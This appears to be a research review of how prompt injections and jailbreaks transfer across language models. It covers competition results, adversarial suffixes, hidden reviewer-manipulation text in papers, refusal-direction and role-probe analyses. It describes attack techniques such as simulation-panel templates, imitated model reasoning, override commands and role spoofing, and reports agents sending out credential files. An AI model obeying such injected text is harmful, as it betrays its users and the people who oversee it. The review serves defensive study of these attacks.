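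GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both failed on 71 injections, compared with about 35 expected if their failures were independent. Part of the excess comes from whether the injection used a button or a link. Buttons worked far better, and 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved one, as did 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Assuming that half of the injections used buttons, this difference alone raises the expected overlap to about 47, which accounts for a third of the excess. In a controlled comparison on one email task, the same 35 texts succeeded 46% of the time with a button and 6% with a link on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The gap was similar on two other models, so some attacks work better than others on nearly every model.

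### A ladder of difficulty

Suppose attacks differ only in strength, and models differ only in how strong an attack must be to break them. Then any attack that breaks the most robust model also breaks the rest, while most attacks that break the weakest model fail on the others. This one-way transfer would occur whatever made the attacks strong or the models robust. The strong attacks might be the most ambiguous ones, or the ones least like anything in safety training, so one-way transfer isn't evidence for either explanation.

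The TRAP results come fairly close to a perfect ladder, where any injection that breaks one model also breaks every less robust model. In TRAP, 80 injections broke GPT-5 and 273 broke DeepSeek-R1. On a perfect ladder, all 80 would also break DeepSeek-R1, and 29% of the 273 would break GPT-5. The observed figures are 89% and 26%. Llama 4 Maverick fits less well. Fewer injections broke it than broke Claude Sonnet 3.7, so all of them should have broken Claude too, but only 78% did.

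In a transfer table, attacks that work on one model but not another can provide evidence about causes, since they point to weaknesses the models don't share. Korgul and colleagues found several such differences. For example, the injections that broke GPT-5 relied most on social proof (claims that others have done the same) and consistency, while DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable to claims of authority.

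Jailbreaks also carry over mostly in one direction. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a study that replayed conversational jailbreaks across open-weight models, the largest model was much less vulnerable to templates found on the others. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that attacks transferred better from OpenAI's o4-mini to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max than in the reverse direction, where the success rate on one set of questions fell to 40%. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's stronger safety alignment. That may well be why o4-mini is harder to break, but anything else that made it harder to break would produce the same asymmetry.

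### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a prompt injection competition that produced far more attacks, all written by people trying to win money. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The success rates exclude four of those scenarios, which belonged to a pilot round.

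Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing code, and let the participant write part of a message, file or web page that the agent would read. An attempt was one run of one text against one model. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

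Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one on every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks succeeded against every model. This fits the ambiguity explanation, but it also fits the safeguards explanation, because even a well-trained model will sometimes fail when attacked 12,000 times, as Opus 4.5 was.

The seventeenfold spread is stronger evidence, because models that all read English well should do about equally badly if the language is to blame. Uneven attention from attackers is also unlikely to explain the spread. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. They conclude that a model's family and "training recipe" matter more than its raw capability.

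Their evidence on capability is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = -0.31, p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from strongly negative to modestly positive. The individual comparisons are more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Within Anthropic's family, however, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5.

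The kind of attack affected success much less than the model did. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitates the model's own reasoning. This comparison is rough because the averages mix easy and hard targets, and a few prolific participants may dominate a strategy.

However, repeated attempts close much of the gap between models. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 63% with a hundred attempts, and The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for rival models on the same benchmark.

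### Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks

For the transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks from each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on all 13 models, including the one it came from, and on two models that had not been in the competition. They skipped attacks that needed image support on models without it.

Every target model now received the same attack texts, so this test compares the models better than the competition did. Success rates varied as much as before, from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. They were much higher than in the competition because every one of these attacks had already worked on at least one model.

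Opus 4.5 supplied 44 of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344, so most of the pool still came from models that are easy to break. Each model's success rate also includes its own attacks, meaning those that had first succeeded against it. Opus's 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least a third of those were its own attacks working a second time, given that attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least 50% of the time when rerun on the same model.

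The attack success rate was 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would still be at least 37% without the 344 attacks originally aimed at it. Two successive models from the same company therefore differed at least twofold on the same texts, which is hard to explain by the ambiguity of English.

The full table shows the familiar one-way pattern:

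- The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries on every other model.
- Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time everywhere except on Opus 4.5, where they managed 1% to 5%.
- None of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

If half of the 44 attacks in the Opus row worked again on Opus itself, the scaled rates would range from 88% to 162%, meaning that the attacks were more reliable on many targets than on the model that people wrote them for. If 80% worked again, the range would be 55% to 101%. With 44 attacks in the row, each cell also has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points.

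Dziemian and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because attacks that get past strong safety training exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities in instruction following", while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. They could be right, but the same table would also be expected if attacks differed only in strength and models only in how hard they are to attack.

Another mundane explanation is that some scenarios may be easier than others. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 are easy, perhaps because the harmful action looks like a natural part of the task, attacks written for them will do well on any model. A fair test would compare the 44 attacks on Opus with attacks on other models from the same 13 scenarios.

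The table offers mixed evidence at best that models from one developer share weaknesses beyond what their place in the ranking would predict. Sonnet 4.5 was the only other source whose attacks worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time, which suggests that Anthropic's models share weaknesses. But Haiku 4.5 is also an Anthropic model, with a success rate close to Sonnet's, and its attacks worked on Opus less than 10% of the time.

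Another caveat is that the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants could also see the whole conversation and the exact target action, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most models ran without extended thinking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 kept it on. Thinking seems to have made Kimi K2 slightly harder to attack, since its attack success rate in the reruns was 30%, compared with 35% without thinking. Each rerun was only a single attempt.

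### Templates that work nearly everywhere

Some attacks worked on many models with only a few words changed. Dziemian and colleagues converted the successful attacks to numerical vectors, linked those with a similarity above 0.8, and found five clusters that spanned at least three scenarios. The largest contains 63 attacks built on one template, which presents the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. This template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Another cluster, in which harmless content leads into a malicious command, also worked on nine models, but in only three scenarios.

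Near-identical text succeeded on nine models, which is about the clearest case of reproduction in the competition. This shows that at least some models share a weakness, but it doesn't identify that weakness. In their abstract, Dziemian and colleagues attribute the universal attacks to weaknesses in "instruction following architectures", and later they suggest a weakness in training for instruction following. These explanations roughly match the two sides of the wider dispute, and the clusters don't show which is correct. CAISI's summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more cautiously describes shared weaknesses as a potential explanation.

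The clusters are also small, with 117 attacks in total, and four of them each contain attacks from only one participant. The number of models a template reached is therefore better evidence that it carries over than the number of attacks.

### Replaying old attacks on later models

Another test runs a fixed collection of attacks on models that did not exist, or were not involved, when people wrote the attacks. Attackers can't have tailored their text to models that came later. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 distinct texts from 839 participants, who tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Direct commands worked on Phi-3, but attacks on GPT-4o mini usually had to look like part of the task.

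An attack counted as successful if it caused an unauthorised tool call. Replayed on newer models, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The rate was 32% on Meta's SecAlign, which is specially trained to resist injections. These rates are not scaled by reruns on Phi-3 or GPT-4o mini, so they show that old attacks still work, but not how much less effective they became.

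Measured transfer depends heavily on which attacks are tested. On earlier agent benchmarks, which mostly reuse fixed templates, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A tester who used only those benchmarks might have concluded that prompt injections no longer transfer to GPT-5.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested the attacks on GPT-4o with a new system prompt, which described it as a coding agent for data analysis, and put the emails in a data file for it to summarise. The same texts succeeded 37% of the time, down from 58%, so most of their effectiveness did not depend on the model being told it was an email assistant. However, the agent could still send email, and the goal was still to make it do so. Other goals required changing the texts, and versions reworded by a language model made the agent upload a file 28% of the time and delete a calendar entry 45% of the time.

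Newly written attacks avoid the selection problem of replayed ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 attacks from a list of techniques that people had used successfully, without feedback from the target models. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. This ninefold difference between two models from the same company, tested on identical text, is again hard to explain by language alone. The researchers warn that such comparisons are descriptive, because the models also differ in architecture, data and settings.

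The prompt around an attack can affect whether it succeeds as much as the model does. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks from an earlier challenge on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and only 7% succeeded. The challenge's prompts contained two warnings against following instructions in emails. Removing both warnings raised the success rate to 25% on a sample of 256, but removing only one left it near 7%. Attacks that used encoding or obfuscation, mostly to evade a detector, almost never transferred.

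### Earlier and later rounds

Gray Swan had already run a larger competition in 2025, with 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that competition, Zou puts the transfer rate between models at 15% to 50%.

The company now turns attacks from its regular competitions into a benchmark for new models, and robustness still differs between developers. In July 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relayed results showing that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and between 20.0% and 43.9% against the three versions of GPT-5.6. The most capable version of GPT-5.6 was the most robust of the three, so capability may well improve robustness among models from the same developer.

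By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, for a total of 1,804, and Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a rate of 1.0% for that model, against 9.2% for the best model from another developer and 24% to 53% for most of the others. (Anthropic has since announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks because they transferred well, so these rates are useful only for ranking the targets. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection but with Anthropic's other filters, and the rival models may or may not have had filters of their own.

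Anthropic leaves out models that participants attacked in the recent competitions, because those models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. This is sensible, and the tendency also shows that attacks differ in how well they work against a particular model, not only in overall strength.

The same document contains stronger evidence against a single ranking of models by robustness. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Without the special protections, and with thinking on, it succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 2.7% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. The order is reversed on the benchmark, where Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 in September, and Opus 5 had beaten Sonnet 5 in July, by 2.0% to 5.9%.

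A single ranking of the models by overall robustness can't explain both orders. Most likely, the newer Claude models inherited different weaknesses from the older ones, and an attacker trained on the older models found weaknesses that competition participants had missed. However, when Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in roughly half of the benchmark's coding runs. If it happened as often with the automated attacker, some of the failures attributed to Fable 5.1 were Opus 4.8's.

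## Comparing plain-language attacks with meaningless strings

Nearly all the attacks in those transfer tables are readable, so their success could depend on how models interpret language. Appending a meaningless string to a harmful request largely removes that possibility. If the same string works on two companies' models, the models share some weakness that ambiguity doesn't explain.

The opposite result, that only fluent attacks transfer, would be less informative. The ambiguity explanation predicts it, but so does the idea that similar training gives models similar habits, such as playing along with a role. Meaningless strings may also fail to transfer because a search program tunes each one too closely to one model's exact weights for it to work on others.

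### The strings of 2023

Much of the belief that meaningless strings transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). Their program repeatedly swaps tokens in a suffix and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. To find suffixes that work widely, they ran the search on 25 harmful requests and two sizes of Vicuna at once, adding two sizes of Guanaco in one run. All of these are open-weight chat models. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to commercial models not used in the search.

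| Share of 388 requests counted as successes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

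The bottom row uses a lenient measure, counting a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to give a harmful answer each time, and the judge looked for refusal phrases, which tends to overstate success. Even so, a single suffix raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 2% to 47%, an increase far too large for the counting method to explain.

But the strings were not entirely meaningless. One contained a fragment of English that in effect asked the model to begin its reply agreeably, a request Wei and colleagues had already used as a jailbreak in plain words. Zou and colleagues also noticed, anecdotally, that searching on more models and requests tended to produce strings with more readable structure. The strings most likely to transfer may therefore have been the ones with the most meaning. The readable part can't fully explain their success, though, since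 asking for an agreeable opening in plain English succeeded only 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5.

When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one long one, the success rate on GPT-4 fell to 24%, because the model more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the ambiguity explanation, because confusing the model made the attack less successful.

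The choice of source model probably mattered too. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and in image recognition, attacks transfer better between a model and its imitator than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training helped their suffixes work on GPT-3.5. They proposed building similar imitators of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would succeed more often. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined as the suffix kept adapting to the source models, a pattern consistent with overfitting.

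### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the same three groupings of Vicuna and Guanaco models. They made three suffixes from each grouping and tested them on 13 open-weight models with 25 harmful requests, using a safety classifier to judge the responses. Six of the models (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) had safety training through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The suffixes barely raised the average success rate on any of these six. They worked to some extent on Koala, MPT and the smaller Guanaco, but hardly at all on OpenChat, although it had no preference optimisation.

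Suffixes didn't carry over reliably even between models in the same family. Those found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and those found on the larger model failed on the smaller one. The second failure is weak evidence about transfer, because suffixes found on the larger model raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points, or about three extra successes in 75 attempts.

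The smaller Llama 2 is vulnerable to such strings, though not to the suffixes found on other models. Zou and colleagues had searched on it directly and found a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests. Something similar seems to be true of Meta's SecAlign, the model specially trained against injections. *Claudini* (2026) describes search methods that were developed on unrelated models and found strings with a 100% success rate when run directly on SecAlign. In that case, the search method carried over between models, not the strings.

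Meade and colleagues replicated part of the 2023 paper, although their results at first seem to contradict it. They used the original settings, including the 388 new requests, the refusal-phrase judge and the best result from three suffixes. They got similar success rates on the four open-weight models that both teams had tested, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They then added the smaller Llama 2 to the same experiment and found no transfer to it.

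The conclusion changed because different models were tested. Zou and colleagues had reported no transfer rates for Llama 2, and neither Gemma nor Starling existed yet. Their measurements hold up, but whether a string transfers depends as much on the target models as on the string. Many of the open-weight models available in early 2023 were easy to break, so a string could work on several of them without exploiting anything very deep.

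Meade and colleagues also tested two other search methods, one of which, AutoDAN, produces fluent text. Its attacks, again developed on Vicuna, transferred inconsistently and did particularly badly on the six preference-trained models. This counts against the simplest form of the ambiguity explanation, in which fluent attacks transfer because every model reads the same language. The attacks that people wrote for the 2026 competition transferred much better, but those people were trying to break robust models, whereas AutoDAN's attacks were developed only on Vicuna.

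### Refusing without being robust

The strongest evidence for the safeguards explanation in this work comes from models that learned safety only by fine-tuning on example answers. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the smaller Llama 2 base model, which had no chat training. One copy learned from answers by Llama 2's own chat version, one from a general set of instructions with safety examples added, and one from examples a model generated from a few written guidelines. All three copies refused direct harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models.

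These copies were much easier to break than the chat version of Llama 2. After 100 steps of searching, suffixes had raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the copies but had not raised it at all on the chat version. Even the copy trained on the chat version's answers learned to refuse without becoming as robust. All of these models started from the same pretrained network and read English about equally well, so the difference must come from their later training. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to some fine-tuned models, including the copy with the added safety examples.

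It is less clear that preference optimisation made the difference. In their most controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one dataset in two ways, by fine-tuning and by preference optimisation. Both versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect the model was too small or had too little data, which is plausible, but the effect of preference optimisation itself remains unproven. Human attackers had also tested several of the robust models extensively.

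Differences in system prompts also complicate the comparison. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat ran with a prompt that told them to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco had one that asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. This could explain why OpenChat resisted without preference optimisation, but it can't explain why Gemma resisted with no system prompt, or the results for the three fine-tuned copies, which were trained with the Llama 2 prompt.

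GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern either. OpenAI trained it on human preferences, yet suffixes from Vicuna worked on it in both studies. The most likely reason is still that Vicuna imitates ChatGPT, which suggests that an attack's success can depend on how similar the two models are as well as on how well each is defended.

There is also newer evidence that strings can work on well-trained models. *SALSA* (2026) describes a method that learns what successful suffixes tend to look like, then generates new ones. The training suffixes came from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method had a 100% success rate on three more recent models, including Mistral Small and a 32-billion-parameter model from a family not used to produce those suffixes. This seriously challenges any claim that preference-trained models are safe from transferred strings. It is weaker evidence that a fixed string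 transfers, because the method generates new suffixes instead of reusing old ones. How much the result counts against the ambiguity explanation depends on how readable the suffixes are.

### Noise that models can read

A string that looks like noise to people may still mean something to a model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences that two small models could translate back into English. The garbled text mixes a few recognisable words and numbers with code fragments, stray punctuation and pieces of other languages. The researchers then asked five other models questions about the content, which was about invented people and companies so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

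The five models answered 80% of the questions correctly from the garbled text, compared with 98% from the original sentences. When Duan and colleagues instead shuffled the original words and inserted special characters, the models still answered 54% correctly. Much of the meaning therefore survives in keywords, but the search that produced the garbled text added something that models not used in the search could also use. On simple arithmetic problems, accuracy was 54% from the garbled text, 88% from the original sentences and 27% from the shuffled words. Models with no chat training could also recover some of the content, so the ability to read garbled text apparently comes from pretraining.

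These strings were designed to carry meaning, but suffixes that make a model comply may not carry any. Even if they did, that would do very little to support the ambiguity explanation, because a message that several models decode in the same way is not ambiguous to them. It is more like a code that people can't read, such as the Base64 requests that Wei and colleagues used, and so points to a gap in safety training.

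### The refusal direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside models for properties that go with transfer. They relied on an earlier discovery called the refusal direction. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

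$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing $\mathbf{v}$ makes it answer harmful ones. The direction therefore causally influences refusals.

Let $\mathbf{a}_i$ be the activations for request $i$ alone, and $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ the activations for the same request followed by suffix $j$. Ball and colleagues measured three properties:

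- The request's alignment with refusal, $\langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{v} \rangle$, is large when the request by itself strongly activates the refusal direction.
- The suffix push, $\langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{ij}, \mathbf{v} \rangle$, is how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

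The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open-weight models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 attempts per model. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

The suffix push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other properties held at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Requests more closely aligned with refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models, and on Vicuna this alignment had a larger effect than the push. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

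The similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. A suffix appears to weaken the model's tendency to refuse largely regardless of what the request is about.

Nearly all of this concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, the easier of the two to break, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The push and the request's alignment had the largest effects on transfer from Llama to Qwen. None of the three properties had a statistically significant effect on transfer from Qwen to Llama, most likely because there were too few successes to analyse.

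Ball and colleagues also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a stronger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% at the two that gave the push the most weight. This suggests that the push contributes to success, though the improvement is small and applies to one model.

The analysis does more to explain how a suffix works than why it transfers between models. Successful suffixes would be expected to push a model's activations away from the refusal direction, since that direction controls refusals. It is harder to explain why the same string does this to two separately trained models. They may represent harmful requests in similar ways, or both may have safety training that is easy to disrupt.

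### Open commands and role-play

Fluent attacks also differ in style, and some styles may transfer better than others. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks based on a persona transferred more than ciphers did. For prompt injections, the most relevant comparison comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Give a Positive Review Only*. They hid instructions to AI reviewers in 100 scientific conference submissions, using tiny white text that people can't see but PDF software extracts. They measured the change in each paper's rating on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged over three reviews.

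Zhou and colleagues began with four fixed texts that real authors had hidden in their papers. An explicit command to ignore earlier instructions raised ratings by 0.66 points on DeepSeek's model but had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another text, which the researchers classify as role-play, addressed the reviewer as a language model and told it to recommend acceptance. It raised ratings by 0.92 points on DeepSeek, 0.82 on GPT-5 and 0.04 on Gemini.

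Combining the open command with the appeal raised the gain to 2.80 on DeepSeek and 1.91 on Gemini, but lowered it to 0.20 on GPT-5. The combined text also told reviewers not to mention weaknesses, which probably explains part of the two increases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training targets well-known override phrases, so the open command made the model reject an appeal that would otherwise have worked. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, but the result is hard to explain in any other way. The fake reviewing guideline, which contained no such phrase, worked best on GPT-5, with a gain of 1.24.

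The wording of these texts leaves little doubt about what the model is meant to do. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek's model to look for injections before scoring, it found 99 out of 100, and its average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 it gave papers without injections. The model could evidently recognise the injections it had obeyed. It found only 24 of the injections written to avoid detection.

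To study transfer, Zhou and colleagues had each model rewrite an injection over several rounds, using its own reviews as feedback. They then tested the best results on all three reviewers:

| Model that wrote the injection, and its usual style | Gain on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain on DeepSeek | Gain on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, role-play | +2.97 | +2.78 | +1.04 |
| DeepSeek, short open commands | +1.79 | +2.94 | +0.15 |
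| GPT-5, long override commands | +2.19 | +2.72 | +2.23 |

Their account of these results is not fully consistent. They write that role-play transferred most broadly, with an average gain of 2.26, and that direct commands fail against well-aligned reviewers. But they also report that GPT-5's injections transferred strongly and had the most even results, and 89% of those injections were override commands in the first round of rewriting. GPT-5's injections had an average gain of 2.38, higher than role-play's, and raised GPT-5's own ratings by more than twice as much as Gemini's role-play did.

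These averages include each injection's effect on the model that wrote it, which isn't transfer. Excluding those results would still leave an unfair comparison, because Gemini's injections would be tested on GPT-5, the hardest target, and GPT-5's would not. DeepSeek is the only reviewer that wrote neither set, and the two scored almost the same on it, at 2.78 and 2.72, both close to the maximum. Role-play clearly beat only DeepSeek's short commands, by 1.04 to 0.15 on GPT-5. There was no comparable test on Gemini.

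The table doesn't show that style caused even that difference. Each style came mainly from one model, and only 56% of Gemini's first-round injections used role-play. Length also varied. GPT-5's commands grew to an average of 634 characters, while DeepSeek's averaged 240, and longer injections can include more detailed demands. A better experiment would have one model write both styles at the same length, with the same demands, and test them on reviewers that had no part in writing them. It would also have to separate an injection's style from what that style implies about who is speaking, since a reviewer might obey a long, official-looking command because it resembles something the developer would write.

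## Testing whether the model misreads the text or reads it and obeys

A model that obeys a command hidden in a document may have mistaken the command for its user's words, or it may have recognized the command as part of the document and obeyed anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. If the model misread the source because the input didn't make it clear, that supports the ambiguity explanation. If the model misread the source even though role tags marked it clearly, or read the source correctly and still obeyed, the failure comes from what the model learned.

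In a jailbreak, the request clearly comes from the user, so the question is usually whether the model fails to recognize that the request is harmful or recognizes the harm and answers anyway.

Testers can ask the model about the text in a separate question, examine its internal activations, or reword the attack without changing its meaning. For a prompt injection in a tool's output, the two failures predict different results:

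| Test | The model misreads the source | The model reads the source correctly and obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Ask who sent the text | It names the user. | It names the tool. |
| Examine the activations | They resemble those for user text. | They resemble those for tool output. |
| Keep the command but make it sound less like a user | Success falls. | Success stays about the same. |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Questioning a model can make it use information that it ignored while working. For example, the DeepSeek reviewer that found injections when Zhou and colleagues told it to look may not have recognised them while scoring papers. Activations can contain information that doesn't influence the output, and rewording an attack can also make it less persuasive or less familiar.

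### Reading the source from the activations

Ye and colleagues examined model activations with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from the activations at one token. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe that predicts who is speaking, because user messages both have user tags and sound like users, so the probe could learn either cue.

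To avoid this problem, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text that were not conversations and placed each one under five different tags, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and a tool. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only how the tag changed the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $\mathbf{h}_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the probability of "user" is the token's Userness:

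$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid \mathbf{h}_t)$$

The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations on four open-weight models. They measured the users' messages under the correct tag and again with the whole conversation under a tool tag, roughly as in a prompt injection. If activations followed the tags, the tool tag would lower Userness to about zero and raise Toolness, the equivalent score for tool output, to about 100%.

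| Average reading for users' messages | Userness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. It affected text in the style of the models' own answers even less, and the probes still scored that text as 85% to 98% the model's. Style therefore has a larger effect than a tag when the two conflict. The probes also recovered most of the roles when the researchers removed every tag. Because the probes had learned only how tags change activations, this means that style changes activations in the same direction as a tag does.

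### Whether the misreading predicts obedience

Ye and colleagues then tested whether these readings are related to attack success. They ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, using 212 frames, some of which claimed that the command came from a particular source. They measured the Userness of the command's own tokens and counted an attack as successful if the agent sent out the file.

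The success rate rose from 2% in the group of trials with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness, so simply claiming a source was enough to shift the activations. Userness also predicted success when the claimed source stayed the same. In a regression, a 10-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

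They found the same pattern with text that imitates a model's own reasoning. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests and used a language model to judge the answers. Imitated reasoning succeeded 63% of the time when it gave a plausible excuse for complying and 60% of the time when the excuse was transparently absurd. If the models had been evaluating the excuses as someone else's argument, they would have rejected the absurd ones far more often. Removing the style of a model's reasoning while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

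The probe results fit this account. On gpt-oss-20b, the probes gave imitated reasoning an average score of 79% for being the model's own, compared with 68% for its real reasoning. The score for the imitated reasoning fell to 29% after the change of style. Attacks of this kind also succeeded between 74% and 92% of the time on models from three other companies, so the weakness isn't specific to OpenAI's training.

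### The tags were not ambiguous

In these experiments, the input always correctly identified who was speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this information is easy to find. In modern chat formats, special tokens mark where each message begins, and only the software that assembles the input can insert them. If a web page contains an imitation of one, the software converts it to ordinary text. A model therefore only has to find the last real marker and read the role name after it, which a two-layer transformer could do.

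So the confusion came from what the models learned, not from the words. This is probably because text under a user tag nearly always sounds like a user. A model can do very well in training by relying on the tag, the style or a mix of both, and ordinary training data does little to penalise relying on style. Edelman and colleagues call this a failure to generalise beyond the training data, which is one meaning of "inadequate safeguards". It would also help explain why the same injections work on different companies' models, because tag and style are correlated in every company's conversation data.

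Without the boundary, style can outweigh the tag, but only if the model has learned to rely on style. *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the conclusion of Ye and colleagues, who expect defenders to keep blocking attacks one by one as new ones appear "unless LLMs achieve genuine role perception". They likewise leave open the possibility that models could achieve it.

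### Limits of the probes

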